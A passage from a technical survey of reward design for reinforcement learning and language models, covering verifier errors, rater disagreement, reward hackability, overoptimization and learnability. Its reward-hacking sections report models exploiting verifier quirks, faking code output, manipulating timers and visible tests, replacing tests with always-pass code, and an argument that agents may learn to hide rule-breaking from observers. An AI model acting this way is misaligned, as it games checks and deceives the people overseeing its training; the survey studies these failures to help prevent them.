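Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report a higher tolerance for errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems, each with three unit tests, and sampled 16 rollouts per prompt. With a chosen probability, they inverted every test result for the whole group. The score is the average reward on 90 validation problems with correct verdicts, which is roughly the share of tests passed. Each figure is the average of the best scores from three to six runs:

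| Groups inverted | J | Peak score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.888 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.892 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.599 |

Up to 20%, the losses are too small to distinguish from chance, although with so few runs and problems a real loss of a point or two is possible.

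At 50%, the test results carry no information on average, so J = 0 predicts no change in the score. Yet the model's score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.599. Part of the reward still carried information, because a response without a properly marked block of Python code got −0.25 and this penalty was never inverted. Responses with code averaged 0.5, so the model could still learn to produce a code block. Many early responses ran out of space before they finished, so better formatting alone could have raised the score. The records don't show how much of the gain came from formatting, and the four runs at this setting varied widely.

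Inverting a whole group is also a mild error. Leaving the format penalty aside, it reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, and if it happens less than half the time, the correct groups outweigh the inverted ones. If all 16 rollouts fail, inversion gives them all the same reward, so their advantages stay at zero. But if the verifier errs on each rollout independently 10% of the time, at least one of the 16 failures gets a reward in about 81% of such groups. If only one does, GRPO gives it an advantage of nearly 4. In the experiments, independent errors at a rate of 10% lowered the peak score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group errors at the same rate.

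Real verifiers probably fall between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight rollouts for the same prompt. Part of that correlation may reflect how hard the prompts were.

### How often real verifiers are wrong

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, when rule-based checkers for mathematics accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were actually correct, and had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. The error rate also depends heavily on the checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers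 accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten but mathematically identical answers.

Unit tests mostly err by passing incorrect programs, because they cover only some of the ways a program can fail. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, an automated attacker found an incorrect patch that passed the tests. But tests written by language models often rejected the reference solution.

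Language models acting as verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, one had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, while a rule-based checker had rates of 0% and 10.4%. J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, is therefore about 0.50 for the language model and 0.90 for the rule-based checker. There are exceptions, such as a reward model with a false positive rate of 2.0% and a false negative rate of 39.2%.

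These rates come from fixed sets of answers, but the policy's answers change during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based verifiers produce more false negatives as the policy gets stronger, and that model-based verifiers are more accurate on fixed data but easier to exploit in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers whose false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the answers improved. The verifier rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A single value of J would describe this verifier badly, because the agent would get the weakest signal on the problems it most needed to learn.

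### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if it also depends on something else, such as a keyword or the format of the answer. A policy can't learn to produce random errors, but it can learn to produce or avoid systematic ones.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by adding errors to a perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Its two main models, from the Qwen3 and OLMo3 families, got about 20% of the sums right before training and about 90% after training with the perfect verifier.

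Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer that it classified as English, so nearly all correct answers initially received no reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. This kind of recovery is possible only if the policy can find a way around the error. A verifier that rejected every answer to one type of question would teach the policy nothing about those questions.

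Systematic false positives did more lasting damage. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the right one, nearly every rollout was earning a reward by about step 50. The false positive rate was then close to 1, so J was close to 0, and the model stopped improving at a lower level than with normal training.

In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the beginning and otherwise solved the sum normally. When the word was "python", the model wrote what looked like Python code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect verifier.

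The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer mistakes at first than the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides, but it led to worse results because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A better predictor combined how often the model already produced the triggering pattern with whether answers with that pattern were better or worse than average. When a pattern went with wrong answers, training collapsed if the pattern was common, but the pattern usually faded away if it was rare.

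Using the perfect verifier for one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the runs that had stalled. The collapsing runs needed it for every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger. (How policies exploit such errors outside controlled experiments is a question of alignment.)

J is still a useful check, because a verifier with J at or below zero can't teach the task through random variation in its verdicts. But a high J before training is weak evidence that a verifier will stay reliable during training if the policy can reproduce the verifier's errors.

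### Wrong reference answers and the disputes about noise

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong reward if the reference answer is wrong. Earlier research had reported that models trained entirely on incorrect reference answers did nearly as well as those trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that 16.4% of those supposedly incorrect answers were right. After they removed these, a mathematics model trained on the remaining wrong answers had 8–10% lower accuracy than one trained on clean data. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

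Ordinary human mistakes caused a similar problem. In a sample of 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries, 372 had errors. Five models were 5–12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on corrected ones.

The errors here were of a different kind from those in Plesner and colleagues' paper, whose title this result seems to contradict. If a reference answer is wrong, then every time the question comes up, the correct answer goes unrewarded and one particular wrong answer is rewarded. J is therefore negative for that question, whatever it is for the whole dataset. The wrong references in the mathematics experiment were also mistakes that the same model had made before, so it was likely to make them again. Plesner and colleagues chose their inversions afresh each time a prompt came up, so no wrong answer could be rewarded consistently.

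Gupta and Joshi resolve several other conflicts the same way, by looking at the type of error and the training setup. In one study, random errors lowered performance by as much as 30.7 points, but the training used a KL penalty, a fixed number of steps and no clipping (a standard limit on the size of each update). Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

Some results remain hard to explain. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that clipping amplifies habits the model already has. Another is that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for only 3.8%.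 A third explanation is that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. In the original study, the gains mostly did not appear in other model families, so they are weak evidence that verifiers don't matter. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so nearly all the evidence on verifier errors has a similar limitation.

There is also a practical disagreement about whether to minimise false positives or maximise J. The formula suggests that false positives matter more when success is rare. In the example with a 2% success rate, removing all false negatives would raise the gap in advantage from 3.4 to about 3.7. Removing all false positives would raise it to about 6.8, even though it would increase J slightly less.

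### When human raters disagree

All of this assumes that each answer is either correct or incorrect. For a reward model trained on human preferences, the "true" reward is a judgement, and people often disagree.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, reports that two raters chose the same summary 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the training of InstructGPT, reports agreement rates of 72.6% among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group.

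Raters may disagree because they make random mistakes about which answer is better. If each rater independently picks the better summary with probability a, two raters agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and agreement of 72% implies that a is about 0.83. The majority choice of three such raters should then agree with a fourth equally accurate person about 78% of the time. The summarisation study found a similar result: taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time in most cases, and about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparison. This suggests that many of the disagreements were oversights, though people who discuss a comparison may also simply persuade each other.

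For more open-ended requests, mistakes seem to be a smaller part of the problem. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two sets of preference data in which several people had rated each pair of answers. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one set and 24% in the other. The researchers analysed samples of these disagreements and attributed most of them to taste or to a vague request. For example, when asked to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

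More raters would give a better estimate of what the majority prefers in such a case, but they wouldn't make the other answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one answer higher by about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed, even if the training data included every individual rating. A language model trained on these scores is therefore steered towards one answer even when raters didn't agree on which was better. Reward models that predicted a range of scores were better at identifying when raters disagreed.

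In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had twenty Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. Raters could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so rewarding only the most popular answer would discard an acceptable one. For instance, someone asked when Malaysia became independent could say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The 79% is weaker evidence than it appears, because raters accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the prompts would have shown the same pattern. The written reasons are better evidence, because some raters defended the discarded answers on coherent local or practical grounds.

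People also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings don't express a preference, because raters have to answer even when they have no opinion. Removing the least consistent raters from a dataset about harmful content changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. Random mistakes would mostly have cancelled out, so the inconsistent raters must have leaned one way. Removing them doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate, since careful people can also be unsure about difficult cases.

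Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking raters the same question more than once, in different words and in a different order, before training on their answers. But if one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both would pass this check, and the reward model would still average their answers to two different questions.

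## Alignment: whether the reward matches the intended goal

A reward can be unambiguous and free of errors and still favour behaviour that its designer doesn't want. Researchers have defined a match between reward and goal in several ways, and a reward that meets only the weaker definitions can still lead to unwanted behaviour once an agent starts to maximise it.

### What counts as a match

The true reward, T, is a hypothetical reward function that captures the intended goal exactly. The reward function the designer writes, R, is a proxy for T. J_T(π) and J_R(π) are the expected returns of a policy π under T and R, respectively.

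The weakest definition concerns only the best policies:

every π that maximises J_R also maximises J_T

Sowerby and colleagues define a correct reward in this way. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that a reward can meet such a definition and still lead to the wrong behavior when the environment changes. Suppose a user likes outcome A best, B next and C least, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

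A stronger definition requires the reward to rank trajectories as the stakeholder does, meaning the person whose wishes it should reflect. For any two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that begin in the same state,

G_R(τ₁) > G_R(τ₂) if and only if the stakeholder prefers τ₁ to τ₂

where G_R is the return under R. Even this isn't enough when chance plays a part. In an example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a self-driving car gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Most people would agree with that order. But a car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, and most people wouldn't. Muslimani and colleagues therefore apply the definition to probability distributions over trajectories as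 well.

The most demanding requirement is that raising the reward never lowers true performance. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_R(π′) > J_R(π) and J_T(π′) < J_T(π)

and unhackable if there are none. The definition allows ties. A reward that is always zero is unhackable, because no policy can raise it, although it is also useless.

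### Measuring the match

Designers usually judge a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. Training may fail even if the reward is right, and the agent may behave well even if the reward ranks other behaviors wrongly.

Muslimani and colleagues propose a measure that needs no training, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A stakeholder compares pairs of trajectories, and the designer checks whether the reward puts each pair in the same order:

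coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ those that tie only for the stakeholder. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. The driving example has four options and so six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the result is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

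The coefficient gives every disagreement the same weight, whatever its consequences. The driving reward gets only one pair wrong, but that pair determines whether a car with a one-in-ten chance of crashing should leave the garage, and the score of 0.67 doesn't reflect how serious that error is.

To find out whether the coefficient helps designers, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. The agent has to stay fed, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. When they had only the reward functions to compare, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw the coefficient, they picked it 93% of the time, and a plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. However,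 the expert ranking came from the same performance measure that the researchers later used to score the agents. The study therefore shows that practitioners struggle to judge reward functions by reading them, but do well when they see how closely each one agrees with the measure used for scoring. It provides less evidence about rankings that come from real stakeholders.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used one team member's comparisons of 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task whose reward is a weighted sum of eight terms. Eleven practitioners then tuned the weights. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise. The groups had only six and five members, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage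 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was also laborious, since participants in both groups changed the weights more than 40 times on average.

The researchers therefore turned the coefficient into a training objective for reward models. For each pair, the model's score is y × tanh[α(G₁ − G₂)], where y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The score lies between −1 and 1, which limits the effect of any one mislabelled pair. With the usual objective, the penalty for contradicting a label keeps growing as the model becomes more confident. Muslimani, Du and colleagues prove that in the limit of large α, mislabelling doesn't change which reward model is best, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. This condition resembles the requirement that J be positive for a noisy verifier.

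If a trusted reward function exists, as it does in benchmarks, researchers can measure its distance from a new one. Subtracting one reward from the other is a poor measure, because multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers a lot but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, while 0.01R and −0.01R are almost equal and rank policies in opposite orders. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen range of transitions and reports √[(1 − ρ)/2], which runs from 0 to 1. A small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by maximising one reward instead of the other, provided the chosen transitions cover those the agent will meet.

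*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that also account for how the environment responds to actions. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The worst loss from using the wrong reward, relative to the range of possible returns, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance. A large distance therefore guarantees that using the wrong reward to choose between some policies can cause a large loss. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm task, sampling noise produced a distance of about 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance was zero, and only 1.71 between a reward and its exact opposite. The estimates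 put the pairs in the right order, but their values meant little by themselves.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because although it sometimes gives a better and a worse result the same score, it never scores the worse one higher.

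Small changes in the true values can make a reward hackable. A reward of 1 per room is unhackable if the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the reward ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom (together worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

All of this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the reward that leaves out the kitchen becomes hackable too. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else has an expected reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a reward of 0 and is worth 1.

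The general result is that when an agent can use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank them all as equal. (The one exception is a true reward that is itself indifferent between all policies.) The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

J_R(π) = Σ R(s, a) F_π(s, a)

F_π(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy π takes action a in state s. These values can be pictured as the policy's coordinates on a map, and each reward as a slope across it. If two slopes point in even slightly different directions, then from any policy that can change a little in every direction, some short step raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are close to optimal, or close to deterministic, therefore doesn't rule out such steps.

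With a finite set of policies, there may be no such step. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that for any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, and any true reward, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set. But the theorem gives no method for finding the proxy without knowing the true reward. Language models and most other modern agents also sample their actions from a probability distribution, so they fall outside this set of deterministic policies.

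The definition is also very strict, as its authors acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only behaviour it undervalues is something the agent would never try. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a looser definition. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy:

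J_T(π) < J_T(π_base)

This is closer to what people usually mean by the term, because it depends on whether training left things worse than before, not on small losses along the way. But a policy that exploits the reward still counts as acceptable if it does slightly better than the base policy.

Almost any reward a designer writes is therefore hackable in the strict sense. Whether an agent will hack it depends on how far training goes and what the agent can do, and has to be tested by experiment.

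### What optimisation does to an imperfect reward

The best-known early case is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The reward fails even the weakest definition of a match, since the policy that earns the most reward doesn't finish the race.

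In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulations, covering road traffic, the response to Covid-19, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in only part of the environment. They then varied the size of the agents' neural networks. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks got more reward but did worse on the true objective. In four of those cases, performance on the true objective dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

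In one of the sudden cases, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true objective was to keep journey times short, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, while large ones learned to stop on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to slow down. Suppose nineteen cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and merging would slow all twenty to 18. If the twentieth car stops instead, the average speed is 19, so the reward is higher even though that car never reaches its destination.

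Pan and colleagues also found such failures when the reward was not a plainly bad measure of the goal. In the motorway case, the agent's reward was negatively correlated with the true reward, but the true reward also fell in cases where the correlation was positive. The correlation is measured on behaviour the agent has already shown, and a more capable agent finds behaviour outside that range.

The researchers chose both the flawed rewards and the true objectives, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice. One of the five is also debatable. The insulin agent reduced patients' health risk, which is what it was rewarded for, and counts as misaligned only for a patient who would accept more risk to save money.

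*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how language models improve and then get worse as they are optimised against a reward model. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they called gold. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models, either with reinforcement learning or by sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n).

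They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far a policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score relative to the initial policy is approximately

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

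Here α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The score from the smaller reward model keeps rising, so someone watching only that score would miss the peak. The best-of-n formula came from data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

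Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The decline must come from systematic errors that the policy can exploit, like those that made models write "python" in the verifier experiments, or from noise that isn't normally distributed. Independent, normally distributed noise would only slow the improvement. If the reward model's score equals the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score is also normally distributed, then selecting for a high score selects partly for noise and partly for quality. With equal variances, the gold score rises on average by half a point for each point the reward model's score rises, so it never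 falls.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed, they prove that the true gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is how much the true reward varies between answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof treats the true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), the data contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

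Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. Curves based on √M (80.3%) and M (57.1%) fit far worse. More data therefore brings steeply diminishing returns. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

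### Reward hacking in recent language models

Language models that work as agents can often read or change the program that scores them, which gives them additional ways to hack the reward. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR has caught frontier models exploiting visible tests, using cached answers and manipulating the timer that measured how fast their code ran.

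*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counted such exploits in tasks where models could use tools. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed. Many of the other models had low but nonzero rates, such as 0.9% for GPT-4o and 0.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models are at least a year old, and a rate of zero applies only to the kinds of exploit the benchmark can detect.

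The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, a related model that had less reinforcement learning and an exploit rate of 0.6%. This suggests that training on checkable rewards can teach a model to look for exploits, but it is only one pair of models, and *EvalSafetyGap* does not draw a general conclusion from it.

Pan and colleagues' results don't mean that more capable models always hack more. On the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and used no exploits, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and used some. The two findings are compatible because Pan and colleagues kept the flawed reward fixed as they made the agent more capable, whereas AI companies also change the reward and the rest of the training.

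Learned reward models are still easy to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models on pairs consisting of a good answer and one written to exploit the reward model. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models weren't always more robust, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than some with 3 or 8 billion. One attack, called hedge stripping, apparently removes expressions of uncertainty. One of the smaller models scored the good answer higher in only 21% of the pairs that used this attack, so a policy trained on its scores would learn to sound too certain.

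### A reward depends on what its checker can observe

A penalty for lying that applies only to detected lies can still leave hard-to-detect lies rewarded. Suppose a lie gains the agent 1 point and detection subtracts 5. If the probability of detection is q, the expected reward for lying is 1 − 5q, compared with 0 for honesty. A clumsy lie with q = 0.5 earns −1.5 on average, and a careful one with q = 0.1 earns +0.5. Training on this reward discourages clumsy lies and encourages careful ones, even though every penalty is deserved. Raising the penalty above 10 would make the careful lie worse than honesty, but for any penalty c, lying still has a positive expected reward when q is below 1/c.

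This differs from goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun, where the wrong goal earned as much reward as the right one during training. Here the wrong goal earns more, so adding training situations of the same kind would only reinforce it.

An agent can also earn reward without achieving the intended goal even when it doesn't lie. Skalse, Howe and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but was wrongly rewarded by the reward model for putting itself between the object and the camera. Similarly, an agent rewarded for passing unit tests can earn the reward by replacing the tests with code that always reports success.

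*Reward Function Design*, the companion essay to *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, argues that this problem affects nearly every reward in the literature, because these rewards depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. According to the essay, when an agent gains by breaking a rule and isn't caught, training reinforces what it did. Over many such cases, the agent learns that breaking rules unobserved is good in general. A sufficiently capable agent would then behave well under observation and wait for an opportunity to do serious harm.

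The weakest step in the argument is the generalisation from small undetected violations to large ones. The essay notes that people don't generalise this way. Most of us would refuse to kill strangers for a trivial benefit, even if nobody could find out. The essay attributes this to human social drives, which it says respond to a person's own thoughts as well as to what others can see. It suggests building rewards that likewise depend on activity inside the agent's network, but it doesn't offer a finished design. The essay is mainly about a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does. Its argument applies to language models to the extent that their abilities come from reinforcement learning.

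A less radical response is to let the checker observe more. Skalse, Howe and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle forbid all forms of tampering if the state it responds to included their effects. A second camera would have exposed the robot's trick, and a checksum would reveal that an agent had edited the tests. Each addition closes a known loophole, but the agent may still find another.

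### Writing a reward that matches the goal

Most designers write a reward by trial and error, training an agent and adjusting the reward when something goes wrong. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) cites earlier research by Knox and colleagues, which found that even experts' rewards for self-driving cars had redundant terms, were open to reward hacking or ranked behaviour differently from how people rank it.

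Designers can find some of these faults before any training. In the driving example, they can calculate how high the risk of a crash must be before staying parked has the higher expected reward. If p is the probability of a crash, the two options are equal when 10(1 − p) − 50p = 0, which gives p = 1/6. Driving therefore has the higher expected reward even if nearly one trip in six ends in a crash. To make the car stay parked when the risk is above one in a million, the designer would have to lower the reward for a crash from −50 to about −10 million. Few people would have guessed that number, or noticed the problem by looking at the original three values.

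Shi and Knox set out a procedure for writing a reward from a plain description of the task. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters, repeating the question until there is no more basic objective to find. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". The designer then chooses one or more measurable outcomes for each basic objective, such as trip duration in seconds. In the boat race, asking why hitting targets matters would probably have led the designer to the objective of finishing ahead of the other boats.

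The resulting list is usually too long, so the designer next selects the cheapest adequate subset. To do this, the designer draws a graph showing which outcomes cause which others. An outcome is covered if the reward measures it directly or if all its causes are covered. Suppose passenger satisfaction depends only on how jerkily the car moves and on the cabin temperature. If surveying passengers costs 10 and sensors for the two causes cost 2 and 1, measuring both causes covers satisfaction at a cost of 3. Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest cover is equivalent to a standard network flow problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

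This step partly conflicts with Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. It replaces an outcome with its causes, which is safe only if the graph includes every cause that matters. If passengers also dislike unnecessarily long routes, the two sensors will not detect this.

The last step sets the weights. The reward is a weighted sum w · x, where x lists the measured outcomes of a trajectory, and the designer finds w by asking a stakeholder to choose between hypothetical trajectories. For example, a stakeholder who would rather save ten minutes than five dollars rules out every set of weights in which a minute is worth 50 cents or less. The algorithm picks each question so that either answer removes a large part of the remaining possibilities. With n outcomes, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to n log(n/ε), where ε is the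 error the designer will tolerate.

The procedure guarantees that some weights always remain that agree with every answer so far, and that the range of possible weights shrinks to the chosen tolerance. It is possible to say what this is worth. If the final weights w are within ε of the true weights w*, and x is the trajectory that w ranks highest while x* is the truly best one, then

w* · x* − w* · x ≤ ε ‖x* − x‖

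because x scores at least as well as x* under w. A reward like this is still hackable in the strict sense, since its weights are slightly off, but the loss from maximising it is small as long as the two trajectories don't differ enormously.

The guarantee requires that every objective have a measurable proxy, that the designer know what causes what, that a weighted sum be able to express the stakeholder's preferences, and that the stakeholder answer without mistakes. If a stakeholder answers each question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting twenty correct answers in a row is about 36%. A wrong answer permanently excludes the true weights, although the damage is small if the two options were nearly equal in value. A designer would discover mistakes through contradictory answers, but the procedure never produces any because it never asks the same question twice, which Shi and Knox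 present as an advantage. They report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet on how well the procedure works with real people's answers.

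## Learnability: why a correct reward that is rarely received teaches nothing

A reward can match the intended goal exactly and still fail to teach it, because it affects the agent only through the updates the learning algorithm computes. If every rollout earns the same reward, those updates are zero or cancel out on average. This nearly always happens with a pass/fail reward on a hard task, since almost every rollout earns 0.

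### Why identical rewards teach nothing

REINFORCE without a baseline multiplies each change to the policy by the return, so a rollout with a return of 0 contributes nothing to the update, whether it stopped one square short of the goal or never left the first square.

A constant reward other than zero hardly helps. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. If the designer stops every attempt after 200 steps, all failures return −200, and REINFORCE without a baseline makes whatever the agent has just done less likely. These changes cancel out on average, because the probabilities of the available actions always add up to 1:

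Σₐ π(a | S) ∇ ln π(a | S) = Σₐ ∇π(a | S) = ∇1 = 0

Until the car first reaches the top, the policy therefore drifts at random. (Step penalties do more for Q-learning, which a later section covers.)

If all of Q-learning's estimates start at 0, as in the five-square corridor, each correction is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0 until the first reward. The estimates stay tied, so the agent keeps moving at random until it happens to reach the goal.

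With a group baseline, every advantage is 0 when a group's answers all fail or all succeed. For a success rate of p and a group of n independent rollouts, the probability of this is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

*AMDKernelVault* (2026) applies this formula to training a model to write code for graphics processors. At a success rate of 6%, about 61% of groups of eight produce no gradient.

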